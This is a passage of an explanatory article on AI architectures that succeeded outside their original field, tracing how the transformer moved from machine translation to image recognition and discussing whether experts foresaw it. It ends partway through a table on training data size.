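# AI architectures that succeeded outside their original field, and whether anyone saw it coming

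## What counts as moving an AI architecture, and what counts as a surprise?

In machine learning, an architecture is the plan of a neural network, fixed before training, that sets which computations the network performs and how they connect. Engineers usually design an architecture for one task, but some have also done well on very different tasks. The best-known example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 for translating between languages. Most leading general-purpose AI models are now based on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it has also improved image and speech recognition. People often call such moves surprises, but the word can mean two different things, and telling them apart takes some background on how neural networks work.

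### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand possible labels. Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on an example, comparing its prediction with the right answer and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Nobody specifies by hand which patterns the units detect. In an image network, the early layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

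Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Compute complicates every comparison between designs, since a new design trained with ten times as much compute may win because of the extra training.

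The simplest architecture connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. For a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, one such layer with as many outputs as inputs has 100 million weights. This design doesn't reflect that neighbouring pixels are usually more closely related than pixels in opposite corners.

A convolutional network builds that fact in. It applies a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, with the same nine weights at every position in the image. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner therefore responds to the same edge anywhere else. The first layer combines only close neighbours, but each later layer works on the output of the one before, so it draws on a wider patch of the image. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections that let information skip some layers.

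A recurrent network processes sequences, such as sentences or sound, one element at a time. It keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at each step from the old memory and the new element, always with the same weights. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the memory has to carry the plural "keys" across four words to "are". Carrying information across long gaps is difficult, so the LSTM, the best-known recurrent design, adds gates that control what enters the memory and what stays there. Since each step needs the result of the one before, a computer cannot process all the words of a sentence at once, which slows training on long texts.

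### Moving a plan, moving weights, borrowing mathematics

Architecture transfer means taking a model design that worked on one kind of task or data and using it on another, usually with fresh training. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues did this with the transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A transformer's core step, self-attention, updates each element of the input by comparing it with all the others. They cut each picture into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and fed the lists to a transformer in sequence, as if each patch were a word. Their two smaller models copy the sizes of BERT, a transformer Google had built for text, but they trained their models from scratch on images instead of reusing BERT's weights.

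Weight transfer reuses the numbers a network learned in earlier training. For example, a developer can take a trained general-purpose model and train it further on a large collection of radiological images. Weight transfer and architecture transfer often occur together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied a text architecture to images, training the network on as many as 303 million photographs and then reusing its weights for smaller image tests.

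The difference affects how surprising a success should be. If a network already trained on millions of photographs does well on X-rays, the obvious explanation is that some of what it learned about pictures still applies. When only the architecture moves from language to another field, nothing learned about language moves with it, so any success has to come from the architecture itself, the new data and the compute.

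Borrowing a mathematical idea is looser than either. Diffusion models produce images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The idea behind them comes from nonequilibrium physics, which studies processes such as ink spreading through water. Physicists had equations for the spreading but no neural network, so researchers still had to work out how to train one to run the process backwards. The borrowed idea also doesn't specify which architecture to use.

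### Inductive bias

How well an architecture works outside its original field depends partly on its assumptions. Training examples alone don't determine what a network should predict for a new case, because many curves can pass through the same points and differ everywhere else. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning method prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. For example, someone who fits a straight line to scattered points assumes that the underlying process is a line plus some random error.

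*Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) puts the idea in logical form, following the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Let D be the training data, x a new case and A(x, D) the prediction that the learning method A makes for it. The inductive bias is then a minimal set of assumptions B for which

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

The prediction follows deductively from the assumptions, the data and the new case together. Without the assumptions B, the data and the new case do not entail any particular answer.

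Locality is the standard example in images. A convolutional filter takes in only pixels that lie close together, on the assumption that they are related. Battaglia and colleagues explain that this works for photographs because nearby pixels are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance. Using the same filter everywhere is a second bias, which fits because the statistics of a natural image are mostly the same from one region to the next. Such biases make a network less flexible, so it needs fewer examples when they fit the data but may never find the best solution when they don't.

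The image transformer has little of this built in. Apart from cutting the picture into patches and one later adjustment for image size, it had to learn from data which parts of a picture are near each other. When trained on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute to the missing biases. It overtook them with between 14 million and 300 million images. A vision specialist who doubted in 2019 that a translation network suited photographs would have had a reasonable argument, and a correct one for datasets of the usual size.

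### A jump is not the same as a surprise

The term "capability surprise" often confuses two questions, whether performance departed from its earlier trend and whether people expected the result. Here, a capability jump is a gain well above the earlier trend, and a capability surprise is a gain that was larger or came earlier than a named group of people had expected. Either can happen without the other, as two invented cases show.

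Suppose the best score on some test has risen 4 points a year for five years and is now 70. Specialists think the easy gains are over and predict a score of 72 in two years. Two years later, a network borrowed from another field scores 78. The specialists' prediction was 6 points too low, so the result surprises them. But 78 is also the score that two more years at the old rate would have produced, so the result is not a jump.

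Now suppose that the best score on another test has been rising by 1 point a year and is now 60. A laboratory announces that it will train a borrowed architecture on a hundred times more data than anyone has used, and its published trial runs show steady gains as the data increases. The specialists read these results and predict a score of 75 for the following year. The model scores 75, which is fifteen years of progress at the old rate in a single year, but nobody who made a forecast is surprised.

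AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's collection of historical cases, separates the two in much the same way. It uses "discontinuity" for progress far above the extrapolated trend, measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and mentions surprise only as something a discontinuity makes more likely. The trend is partly a matter of choice, as the group says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it uses judgment to decide how to extend a past record.

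The choice of what to plot matters just as much. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that language models' overall error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the models grow, while skill at a single task can appear abruptly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. These are larger copies of one design, not a design moved to a new field, but judging a transfer by one test can mislead in the same way. The horizontal axis can also mislead. Ganguli and colleagues plotted skill against model size. If a laboratory makes its model a hundred times larger within a year, the result may be exactly on the curve for size and far above the curve for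 calendar time.

Unexpected gains matter for AI safety because developers and governments rely partly on pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the unpredictable appearance of new capabilities as a technical difficulty in managing AI risks, since safeguards take time to prepare.

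### Surprising to whom?

Whether a success was a surprise depends on whose expectations are considered. The inventors of an architecture know its strengths in detail but may know little about the field that later adopts it, and they have some reason to promise a great deal. Other machine-learning researchers have a wider view of which designs tend to work, but they tend to favour whatever is currently most successful. Specialists in the receiving field, such as meteorologists or structural biologists, know why their problem has been hard and how many earlier claims failed. The opinions of these three groups survive mostly as remarks in papers and interviews, which seldom include a numerical estimate.

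In a 2022 tournament, 169 people estimated the probability of future events. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their estimates with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

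One event given an 8.6% chance proves little, since about one in twelve such events should occur. The gap between the groups is more informative, because the same result was a moderate surprise to one and a large surprise to the other. Both figures are limited evidence on architecture transfer, because forecasters in the tournament predicted what AI would achieve, not which design would achieve it, and the experts were not mathematicians forecasting their own field.

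The tournament also shows that people's expectations can differ from a forecast that simply extends the current trend, so a result can confirm one and refute the other. Over all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from AI to renewable energy, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule.

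### The facts to establish

Judging a transfer requires five facts: when the design appeared, when somebody first tried it in the new field, when it beat the best existing method there, by how much, and what people had said beforehand. The image transformer is an example of how people can get each of these facts wrong.

The transformer dates from 2017, but the date of the first attempt to use it on images depends on how much alteration one allows. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cite work from 2018 that applied self-attention to images but let each pixel draw only on its neighbourhood, and a 2020 model very similar to their own that worked only on small pictures. Counting the 2018 work makes the transfer look like a gradual approach over two years, while counting only a nearly unmodified transformer on ordinary photographs makes it look like a success almost at the first try. Failed and half-successful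 attempts are easy to overlook afterwards, and leaving them out makes any transfer look more sudden.

How far the transformer beat earlier systems depends on the measure. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, the largest image transformer scored 88.55%, barely above the best earlier system, a convolutional network that scored 88.4% or 88.5% depending on the version. But the transformer took only about a fifth as much processor time to train. The architecture may not explain all of that difference, because training schedules and other settings also affect processor time, according to the paper.

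What people said beforehand is the hardest evidence to find. A dated prediction is the strongest kind, and a recollection given after the success is much weaker. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that weak results on small datasets "may be expected", but they wrote it in the paper that reported those results, so the remark explains the outcome without showing that anyone foresaw it. Silence is even harder to interpret, because if no vision researcher before 2020 wrote that transformers would overtake convolutional networks, they may have thought it unlikely or never considered it. Only a recorded doubt shows that someone considered the possibility and misjudged it.

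## What does a transformer compute, and what did its inventors expect of it?

The transformer began as a faster replacement for the recurrent networks that dominated machine translation in the mid-2010s. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the design and tested it on translation. The eight authors, nearly all at Google, wrote in slides and blog posts that year that they planned to use it on images, audio and video, and one of the eight noted that it did not work on images.

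### Attention before the transformer

In 2014 a typical neural translation system used a recurrent encoder to read the source sentence one word at a time, and then a recurrent decoder to write the translation one word at a time. All the information the decoder received about the source had to fit into the encoder's final memory, which was the same size for a forty-word sentence as for a four-word one. Polosukhin (2017), in slides also called *Attention Is All You Need*, described this memory as a bottleneck.

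Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the bottleneck in 2014 by adding attention. Before writing each word, their decoder took a weighted average of the encoder's states at all the source words. When it was about to write the German for "house", most of the weight could fall on the state at "house".

Attention quickly spread beyond translation. A lecture by Neubig (2017) lists uses on images and speech from 2015, and work from 2016 on self-attention, in which the words of a sentence attend to each other. Nearly all of these systems kept a recurrent network underneath. One exception was a 2016 model for comparing sentences, which Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's inventors, helped develop.

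Other groups had tried replacing recurrence with convolutions. Their networks, ByteNet and ConvS2S, processed all the words at once, but relating two words took more steps the further apart they were. Vaswani and colleagues dropped both recurrence and convolution and kept attention. Llion Jones, one of the paper's eight authors, recalled in a public conversation in 2024 that the team had been removing parts of the model to see how much worse it performed, and was surprised to find that the results improved, according to NVIDIA's account.

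### Self-attention step by step

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, explained the core step with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The word "river", four words after "bank", settles its meaning. A transformer can give "river" a large weight in one step, without working through the words in between. Uszkoreit reported that the team's English–French model did this.

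Each token enters the network as a vector, which is simply a list of numbers (512 of them in the standard 2017 model). The network multiplies this vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what a token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to others, and the value is the information it passes on. To update one token, the network then does the following:

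1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token, itself included, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is the dot product, a score for how well the two match.
2. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query.
3. It applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1.
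4. It multiplies each token's value by that token's weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, one row per token, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose there are three tokens, and the token being updated has the query (1, 0). Here d is 2, so the network divides by √2, or about 1.41.

| Token | Key | Dot product with (1, 0) | Divided by √2 | e to that power | Weight |
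|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 |

A and C get equal weights although their keys differ, because the query's second entry is 0, which means the second entry of a key has no effect. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output is 0.40 × (10, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 10) + 0.40 × (5, 5), or about (6, 4). Every other token has its own query and so its own weights. The calculation for one token doesn't depend on the result for another, so a graphics chip can do them all at the same time.

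The division by √d matters more for longer vectors, because their dot products add up more terms and tend to be larger. In the 2017 model, d was 64. Raw scores of 8 and 0 would give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. A small change in the query would then hardly alter the output, so the gradients used in training would be very small. Dividing by √64 turns the scores into 1 and 0, and the weights into 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why the division helped.

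### Several heads, word order and layers

Self-attention combines words into a weighted average, which loses information about where each contribution came from. A convolution keeps that information for later layers by applying different weights to the word on the left and the word on the right. Kaiser summed up self-attention's drawback in the slides *Tensor2Tensor Transformers* as "a weighted average" followed by a sad face.

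The remedy was to run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned tables for queries, keys and values. The standard model had eight heads, each producing 64 numbers per token, and joined their outputs into one vector of 512. In the trained network, some heads appeared to link "its" to the noun it stood for, and others appeared to link a verb to a distant word that completed its phrase. Translations scored 0.9 points lower with a single head of the same total size than with the best setting, and slightly lower than the best with 32 heads.

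The formula also ignores order. In the worked example, listing token C before token A changes nothing, since the sum is the same. A network with only this step would compute the same new vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on its position, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

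PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position in the sentence and i picks out a pair of entries in the vector. The shortest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the longest about every 63,000. The team chose waves because moving a fixed number of places along the sentence is then the same simple transformation from any starting point, which might help the network learn rules such as "look two words back". The exact choice turned out to matter little, since the score was 25.8 with waves and 25.7 with position vectors found by training, which are now usually called position embeddings.

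After attention, a small ordinary network processes each token separately. Both steps have shortcut connections, like those in a ResNet, that add each step's input to its output. The encoder stacks six such layers. The decoder has six more, with two differences. First, the prediction of a word must not depend on the words that follow it, so the network sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Second, each layer has an extra attention step in which the queries come from the translation and the keys and values from the source sentence, much as in the 2014 design.

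### A formula without words

Only the first and last steps of a transformer are specific to language. The first uses a table to assign a vector to each of about 37,000 pieces of words, and the last turns vectors back into probabilities for the next piece. The layers in between operate on rows of numbers, whatever they stand for. The network adds information about word order separately, so an engineer could replace it with, say, the row and column of an image patch.

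The calculation can run on other data, but the 2017 paper contains a reason to doubt that it would run well, because the number of comparisons in self-attention grows with the square of the input's length. A sentence of 50 tokens needs 2,500 comparisons in each head. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels, with one token per pixel, needs 100 million. Vaswani and colleagues put the work per layer at roughly n² × d for self-attention and n × d² for a recurrent network, where n is the number of tokens and d now stands for the full vector length. With vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention does about a tenth of a recurrent network's work on the 50-token sentence and about twenty times as much on the image. For long inputs, they suggested letting each token attend only to nearby tokens, although information would then need several steps to cross the input.

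### The 2017 translation scores

BLEU, the usual measure of machine translation, scores from 0 to 100 how much a machine's output overlaps with human translations of the same text. Vaswani and colleagues trained on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The table compares their results with those of the best earlier systems. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are combined. The operation counts are the team's own estimates.

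| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training operations, German | Training operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, single (mixture of experts) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Recurrent, ensemble (Google's GNMT) | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Convolutional, ensemble (ConvS2S) | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
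| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On German, the large transformer beat the best earlier single network by more than 2 points with about the same compute. On French, it did better than any earlier single network but slightly worse than the ensembles, which used about fifty times as much compute. A later version of Kaiser's *Tensor2Tensor Transformers* slides lists 41.8 for French, above the ensembles.

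The gain in quality was not unusual for the period. According to the same slides, Google's recurrent system had raised the English–German score from about 21 to 25 the year before. The reduction in compute was more striking, since even the standard transformer, trained for twelve hours on eight chips, beat every earlier system on German.

The team tried one other task, also involving language: working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With few adjustments, a small transformer scored 91.3 out of 100 after training on 40,000 sentences, and 92.7 with about 17 million more. The best specialised parser scored 93.3. In the paper, the team wrote that the model performed "surprisingly well" for one that hadn't been tuned to the task. A couple of months later, Uszkoreit wrote in a blog post that the success was perhaps "not that surprising" given how well the network tracked relations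 between words.

### Faster hardware and more data

Uszkoreit gave a fuller account of the motive more than five years later, in the podcast interview *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit*, by Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb (2023). He recalled that about two years before the paper, the team saw that recurrent networks could not make use of the data Google had. As far as he knew, the company's first neural translation system never trained on all the available sentences. Google's search problems offered a thousand to ten thousand times more text. On those problems, simple networks beat recurrent ones because they trained ten to a hundred times faster and could train on far more examples, even though they ignored word order and so couldn't distinguish "all restaurants nearby except Italian" from "all Italian restaurants except nearby". The team wanted a design that kept the speed without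 discarding sentence structure.

Documents from 2017 confirm the part about hardware. Vaswani and colleagues open their paper by complaining that recurrent networks must work step by step, and Uszkoreit praises the transformer's fit with modern chips in his post. The part about data rests mostly on the recollection. Vaswani and colleagues used standard public datasets, and they presented the transformer's success at parsing after training on only 40,000 sentences as a strength. They observed that bigger models did better, but they didn't argue that the transformer would keep improving with far more text, which later became one of the main reasons for using it.

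### What the inventors wrote at the time

In their conclusion, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they planned to extend the transformer to "input and output modalities other than text". They named images, audio and video, and said they would investigate restricted attention to handle such large inputs. This plan appeared in the first paper on the architecture, before anyone had shown that it would succeed, but they gave no date and no estimate of how well it would work.

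Seven of the eight inventors were already working on a broader project, MultiModel, which they presented in the same month. It was a single network trained on eight tasks: labelling photographs, describing photographs in words, recognising speech, parsing English, and translating in both directions between English and German and between English and French. *One Model To Learn Them All*, the MultiModel paper, starts from the complaint that every new problem required its own research into architecture and a long period of tuning. In MultiModel, small separate networks converted each kind of input into a common format, which a shared encoder and decoder then processed. Kaiser and Gomez (2017) explained in a blog post, *MultiModel*, that the shared part combined components from different fields, including convolutions from vision and attention from language. They predicted that models trained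 across several domains "will be the next step in deep learning".

MultiModel set no records, and it gave little reason to think that attention would help with images. *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017) reports 67% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs both with and without the attention layers. Convolutions processed the images in both cases, and the paper reports no run in which attention alone processed them. Kaiser and Gomez were surprised that training on photographs improved the network's parsing of English. That is closer to weight transfer than to architecture transfer, since the same trained weights served both tasks.

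Kaiser (2017) gave a talk titled *Tensor2Tensor Transformers* at Stanford on July 20, about five weeks after the paper. The slides under that title include a page on MultiModel with the line "Images still like convolutions (pure attention doesn't work)". Kaiser had helped invent the transformer and had just worked on a model that handled images, so he was in a very good position to judge. But the slide gives no figures and does not describe what the team had tried. It reports a failure in 2017 and makes no prediction, though the word "still" suggests that Kaiser may have expected this to change.

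The doubt and the plan are also compatible, because the team expected attention to be used on images in an altered form, restricted to neighbourhoods or combined with convolutions. They did not predict in the paper or the slides that a nearly unmodified transformer would overtake convolutional networks at labelling photographs, as it did in 2020. On August 31, 2017, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had "already started applying" the transformer to images and video, but he gave no results.

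Kaiser's later slides, which link to a post of February 2018, include the first results on generating pictures. People mistook the output of an attention-based image model for real photographs 36.9% of the time, where 50% would be perfect, compared with 11% for the best rival listed. A few pages later, the slides still include the line that pure attention doesn't work. Kaiser's suggested commands for the team's software library use the transformer for translation, summaries and speech recognition, but a convolutional network for labelling images.

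In the same slides, Kaiser looked further ahead than any source from 2017. Kaiser imagined that a good model of long sequences might become a story-teller, a painter or a composer, and for video "a world model, or a fake news tool?" On the last page, Kaiser asked how realistic text, images and video will change society. To show the state of the art, the slides included made-up encyclopedia articles, including one about a Japanese punk band called The Transformer, in which a member named Michio Kono recruits a new bassist with the same name. Kaiser's questions were good ones to ask in 2018, but Kaiser attached no probabilities or dates to them.

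Outsiders at first saw the transformer as a language technology. One of the three anonymous NIPS conference referees for *Attention is All you Need* (2017) called the work "already the talk of the community" and expected "significant impact on the field of NLP [natural language processing] almost instantly". None of the three mentioned images or any other field, but they were judging a paper on translation, so this is only weak evidence that they didn't foresee wider uses. The forecast about language was specific and soon proved right. Polosukhin's slides from October 2017 also cover only translation and parsing.

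### What they recalled later

The inventors' ambition sounds grander in what they said after the transformer succeeded. In *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), Vaswani said his personal aim had been "a universal model" that would combine all kinds of data as the brain does. In the 2024 conversation that NVIDIA described, Aidan Gomez said the goal of handling every type of data "was there on day zero". NVIDIA's list of those types includes biological data.

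MultiModel is good evidence that this team wanted one network for many kinds of data in June 2017, rather than only remembering it that way later, as people tend to do. It is weaker evidence that they expected the transformer alone to be that network, since MultiModel needed convolutions. The 2017 conclusion mentions only images, audio and video, not biological data. Uszkoreit took a more modest view in the 2023 interview, saying that new architectures arise from specific problems and, if they make a real difference, tend to be useful elsewhere as well.

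Looking back, the inventors claim less foresight about products. Dawson writes that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot released in November 2022, was not necessarily Vaswani's goal when work on the transformer began in 2016. Polosukhin told NBC Chicago that Google Translate started using transformers in 2018, with a "massive improvement". The transformer was designed for translation, and it was another four years before a product based on it became popular with the general public.

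## How did a translation network come to read images?

In February 2018, eight months after the translation paper, five of the transformer's eight inventors published a version that generated small pictures. A nearly unmodified transformer did not match the best convolutional networks at labelling photographs until October 2020. Most of the work in between aimed to avoid the computation needed to compare every pixel with every other.

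Networks that label ImageNet photographs often receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. With one token per pixel, every attention head in every layer would compare about 2.5 billion pairs (50,176²), a million times as many as for a 50-word sentence. To avoid this, engineers can limit which pixels the network compares, shrink the picture, or have each token represent a larger piece of it.

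### Attention within a neighbourhood

In *Image Transformer* (2018), Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues limited how many values the network compared. Their network treats a picture as a long sequence of colour values and predicts each value from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The team considered even that too many for full attention, in which each value can draw on all the earlier ones. They split the sequence into blocks of 256 values and let each value draw only on earlier values in its own block and on the 256 values before the block.

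The usual score for such a model is the average number of bits needed to record each colour value, given the model's predictions. Lower is better, and a value takes 8 bits without any prediction. The Image Transformer needed 3.77 bits on ImageNet, against 3.83 for the convolutional model that the team took as the previous record. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, it needed 2.90 bits, against 2.85 for PixelSNAIL, a rival that also used self-attention. The size of the neighbourhood made a much bigger difference. A smaller version of the network needed 4.06 bits with blocks of 8 values and 2.99 with blocks of 256, which suggests that restricting the neighbourhood saved computation but reduced quality.

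Convolutional networks were much stronger at labelling photographs, a different task. In *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models* (June 2019), Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues replaced each 3 by 3 filter in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with attention over a neighbourhood of 7 by 7 positions. They also replaced the opening filter, which works directly on pixels, with an adapted form of attention. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.6%, with 12% fewer operations and 29% fewer weights.

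Even so, the new network ran more slowly than the old one, because chip makers and software engineers had spent years optimising convolutions and nobody had done the same for local attention. Ramachandran and colleagues thought faster code might come if enough researchers decided attention was worth pursuing. Almost two years later, such code still did not exist, according to *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021).

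Two of the team's other tests gave reasons for doubt. Networks did best with convolutions in the early layers and attention only in the later ones. When the researchers removed the comparison of image content, so that a head weighted each neighbour only by how well its query matched the neighbour's relative position, accuracy fell by just half a point. Much of the benefit apparently came from using the neighbours' positions, which a convolution also does.

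The reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published for this paper are a rare record of what specialists thought at the time. One anonymous referee called the findings "interesting but not surprising". Another considered the idea novel and significant. A third objected that local attention gives up long-range connections, which had been the reason for using attention. The first referee, however, was judging a ResNet with its filters replaced by attention, which was a smaller step than using a plain transformer for photographs.

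### Attention that imitates convolution

In November 2019, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, three researchers in Lausanne, studied how attention layers process images. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, they proved that an attention layer with nine heads can reproduce any 3 by 3 convolution if each head produces enough numbers per pixel.

In their construction, every head specialises in one of the nine positions in the filter. Let Δ be the head's chosen offset, such as "one pixel up and one to the left", and δ the actual offset of some other pixel from the one being updated. The head gives that pixel the score

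−α‖δ − Δ‖²

where ‖δ − Δ‖ is the distance between the two offsets and α is a positive number. The pixel at exactly the chosen offset scores 0 and all others score less. With α = 5, softmax gives the chosen pixel about 97% of the weight, and as α grows the share approaches 100%. Each head then passes on the content of a single neighbour, multiplied by its own table of learned weights. Adding up the nine results gives the same output as a convolution.

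This shows that a transformer can imitate a convolution, but not that training will lead it to do so. To test whether it would, Cordonnier and colleagues trained a six-layer attention network on CIFAR-10. They combined each 2-by-2 square of pixels into one token, so a 32-by-32 image became 256 tokens. In the first layers, the heads learned to attend to a grid of positions around each token, while deeper layers attended to wider areas. The network scored 93.8%, the same as a small ResNet, but needed almost six times as many operations.

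That version weighted tokens only by position. When the team let it compare content as well, as an ordinary transformer does, accuracy fell to 87.1%. They attributed the drop to the larger number of weights, which probably made the network harder to train, and believed further work could close the gap. They also wrote that full attention "cannot be applied to bigger images". Even with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, an ImageNet photograph would have 12,544 tokens, and each head would compare 157 million pairs.

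### Predicting pixels with GPT-2

OpenAI tried shrinking the picture instead. For *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (June 2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained an almost unmodified copy of GPT-2, the company's language model, to predict pixels. A full-size photograph, with one token per colour value, would have had 150,528 tokens, too many for even a single layer to fit on a graphics chip. The team reduced photographs to between 32 and 64 pixels a side and created a palette of 512 colours, so that each pixel became one token instead of three. The largest pictures then had 4,096 tokens.

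The network, image GPT, learned to predict pixels in unlabelled photographs. To test what it had learned, the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on the outputs of its middle layers. The largest version, with 6.8 billion weights, reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet. A smaller version reached 72.6% when the researchers also adjusted its weights using labelled examples. The same network reached only 53.2% when trained on labels from scratch, so it had learned something useful about the content of pictures by predicting pixels.

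Image GPT took a lot of computation to train. Synced (2020), a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's estimate that one version took roughly 2,500 days of processing on a V100 graphics chip, while MoCo, a rival system with similar performance, needed about 70. The best rival in the team's comparison, also trained without labels, scored 76.5% with about a twentieth as many weights as the largest image GPT.

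In the accompanying post, *Image GPT*, OpenAI acknowledged that transformers had not yet produced strong features for labelling images. Chen and colleagues recommended more efficient kinds of attention, such as local attention. They did not propose making each token cover a larger piece of the picture, an approach that worked four months later.

### Sixteen by sixteen

Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, including Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-inventor of the transformer, cut each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph then has 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all, and each patch is treated as a token.

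| One token covers | Tokens | Pairs to compare, per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50,176 | about 2.5 billion |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 12,544 | about 157 million |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 196 | 38,416 |

Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a table of learned weights to get the patch's vector, which has 768 entries in the smallest of the team's three main models, ViT-Base, and 1,280 in the largest, ViT-Huge. It then adds a learned position vector. A standard transformer encoder processes the patch vectors together with one extra token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, and the network predicts the label from that token's final state.

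The patches are numbered from 1 to 196, and nothing in the network specifies that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. Giving the network rows and columns instead did not improve accuracy. In a test with five labelled examples per class, accuracy was 64.2% with simple numbering, 64.0% with rows and columns, and 61.4% with no position information. After training, patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the grid layout during training.

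Attention no longer compares individual pixels inside a patch, so the first table of weights has to capture whatever fine detail matters. But using patches let the team run existing language software almost unchanged. They also built a more specialised network, in which each position attends along its own row and column, but it was extremely slow on Google's chips even though its operation count looked reasonable.

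### A small gain in accuracy at a much lower cost

The best results required JFT, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their models with two leading convolutional systems also trained on JFT: BiT-L (a very large ResNet) and Noisy Student (which used the photographs without their labels). A TPU-core-day is one core of a Google TPU v3 chip running for one day.

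| System | Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4–88.5% | 12,300 |

ViT-Large was slightly more accurate than BiT-L and used about a fifteenth of the processor time. On a set of 19 small tests, which included medical and satellite images, both scored 76.3%.

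Because these systems differed in more than their architecture, the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained 18 networks on JFT (seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids that fed the output of a ResNet into a transformer) and counted the operations. The transformers reached the same average score on five tests with about a half to a quarter of the compute. The largest ResNet reached 87.2% on ImageNet with 3.3 × 10^21 operations, while a transformer reached 87.1% with 1.6 × 10^21. The hybrids were slightly better than pure transformers at small sizes, but not at the largest. This somewhat surprised the team, who had thought convolutions might help at any size.

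### Why more data reversed the order

When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformers scored lower on it than ResNets, and the larger transformer scored lower than the smaller one.

| Training photographs | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
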